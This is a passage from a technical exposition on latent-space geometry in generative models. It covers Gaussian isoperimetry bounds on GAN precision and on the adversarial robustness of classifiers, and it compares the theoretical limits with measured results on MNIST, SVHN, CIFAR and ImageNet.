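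Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023) apply this theorem to GANs in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*. They measure precision, the share of generated samples that fall within the real data's range, and prove that a generator with this division has nearly the best possible precision if $L$ is large enough. They also give an upper limit on precision, in which the unavoidable loss grows with $\sqrt{\ln m}$. One lemma used to prove this limit is too strong as printed. It implies that the ramp decoder with slope 10 has a precision of at most 32%, but its actual precision is 62%. The loss still grows with $\sqrt{\ln m}$ if one measures the gaps between the groups instead of the distances between their centres.

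Trained GANs come close to this division on simple data. The best division has flat borders, so a linear classifier should predict an image's class from its latent vector. It did so for 90% of MNIST samples and about 65% to 71% of CIFAR-10 samples, but for only about 30% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When Issenhuth and colleagues varied the generator's width on CIFAR-10, precision and the linear classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. A good division may improve precision, or wider generators may just do better at both.

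They also tried rejecting latent vectors near the borders. The remaining vectors lie in separate regions, so they no longer follow the Gaussian distribution that the limit assumes. On CIFAR-10, this raised one GAN's precision from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its recall (the share of real images that the generator can approximate) from 62.6% to 59.2%.

### Every classifier has a boundary nearby

The second consequence concerns classifiers that read the decoder's images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, consider a classifier of any kind, which could even be a person. Suppose it puts half of the decoder's images in each of two classes. Each class then corresponds to a latent region with probability 1/2. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least $\Phi(r) - \tfrac12$ of all latent vectors are in the first region but within $r$ of the second, and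 the same holds the other way round. A latent move of length $r$ moves the image by at most $Lr$. The share of images that have a differently classified image within a distance $\eta$ is therefore at least

$$2\,\Phi(\eta/L) - 1.$$

This reaches one half at $\eta \approx 0.67L$. For $L = 5$ this distance is 3.4, while the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest one with a different label is 6.4. The distance shrinks with more classes, to $0.36L$ for ten equally likely classes and $0.25L$ for 100.

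Making a decoder less sensitive to its latent vector brings the classes closer together in image space. With two equally likely classes, at least half of the latent vectors are within 0.67 of a class boundary whatever the decoder, and moving that distance changes the image by at most $0.67L$. A classifier that reads the decoder's output therefore can't have a certified radius above 0.67 for more than half of the latent vectors.

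The bound is exact if the boundary in latent space is flat and the decoder stretches every distance by a factor of $L$. Classifiers that cut the latent space into many separate pieces are less robust. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many of these small perturbations, which helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another.

The theory was tested with GANs whose latent vectors had 100 entries. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images have a differently classified neighbour, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or an image. The measured ranges cover three classifiers per dataset.

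| | Upper limit from the theorem | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), latent space | 1.6% | 0.61–0.66% |
| SVHN, neighbour is a decoder output | 36% | 3.1–3.3% |
| SVHN, neighbour is any image | 36% | 0.39–1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, latent space | 1.6% | 0.25–0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, neighbour is a decoder output | 10% | 0.48–0.83% |
| CIFAR-10, neighbour is any image | 10% | 0.02–0.20% |

In latent space, the limit is within a factor of about 3 to 6 of the measurements. In image space, it is at least ten times too large, partly because it uses a single number for the decoder's smoothness, which varies from place to place. The classifiers were much more fragile than the theorem requires, so it does not explain most of their fragility.

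### Errors or ambiguous images?

Fawzi and colleagues count changes of label, whether or not the new label is wrong. Even a perfect classifier has boundaries, and a continuous decoder that generates both 3s and 7s also generates images in between that are neither. In the ramp decoder, outputs of 0.1 and −0.1 fall on different sides of a boundary at zero, but both are blends, and no label for them is clearly wrong. Some of the nearby images in the theorem may also be blends, and calling them adversarial examples would be misleading.

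Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, a very smooth decoder with many latent entries cannot accurately model natural images. They suggest conditional models, which use a different function for each class, as one possible alternative.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, take up that idea and count only errors against the true label. With a separate decoder for each class, no path through latent space has to connect a 3 to a 7. The isoperimetric inequality then applies to the region of latent vectors whose images the classifier gets wrong. If that region has probability $\alpha$ in every class, the share of images within $\eta$ of an error is at least

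$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \eta/L\big).$$

An error rate of 5% becomes at least 26% when $\eta = L$. A classifier that makes no errors has no error set to enlarge, so the formula places no limit on it.

Zhang and colleagues estimated constants of about 8 to 10 for several digit classes of a conditional MNIST GAN. At a distance of 3, the theory allows a classifier to keep up to 97.2% accuracy under attack, but the best one they trained kept 58.9%. For images of ten ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN, another conditional GAN, the limit at a distance of 2 was 81.8% and the best trained classifier kept 49.1%. They conclude that claims about the inevitability of adversarial examples do not apply to real images. Their numbers all come from generated images, however, and support only the narrower conclusion that this particular argument doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable. The constants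 are sampled estimates and are probably too low, which makes the theoretical limits look stricter than they are.

For an unconditional MNIST GAN, they estimated a constant of 27 and reported that Fawzi and colleagues' bound is then vacuous at distances below 3. This is true of the simplified formulas in the 2018 paper, but the exact formula, with ten equally likely digits, still shows that at least 18% of images are within a distance of 3 of an image classified differently.

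### Other latent distributions and loose bounds

Both arguments assume a Gaussian latent distribution, but weaker versions hold for others. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the classifier result to a broader family and shows how to handle latent entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Applying $\Phi$ to each entry of a Gaussian vector produces such entries, and this map has Lipschitz constant $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$. The formulas therefore hold with $0.4L$ in place of $L$, which makes the limits stricter for the same $L$. Tam and colleagues cover all log-concave densities, including the Laplace and exponential, with a constant that depends on the distribution.

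The arguments fail if the latent distribution consists of separate clusters. They also barely apply to an autoencoder that only reconstructs images. Its latent vectors are encodings of real images, and these encodings can spread far beyond the prior, as they did in Barrett and colleagues' constrained VAEs.

The other requirement is a tight Lipschitz bound $L$, because a loose one gives a valid but weak result. For a decoder with a true constant of 10 and a product of spectral norms of 1,000, the product guarantees only that at least 0.4% of samples fall between two groups 10 apart, while the true constant guarantees at least 38%. For the classifier result, the product gives a distance of 670, which is uninformative for images that are at most 28 apart.

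The first inequality also gives a lower bound on a decoder's Lipschitz constant. If a decoder generates two groups 10 apart equally often and puts only 1% of its samples between them, its constant is at least 399. A user can estimate these shares without access to the weights by generating images and counting.
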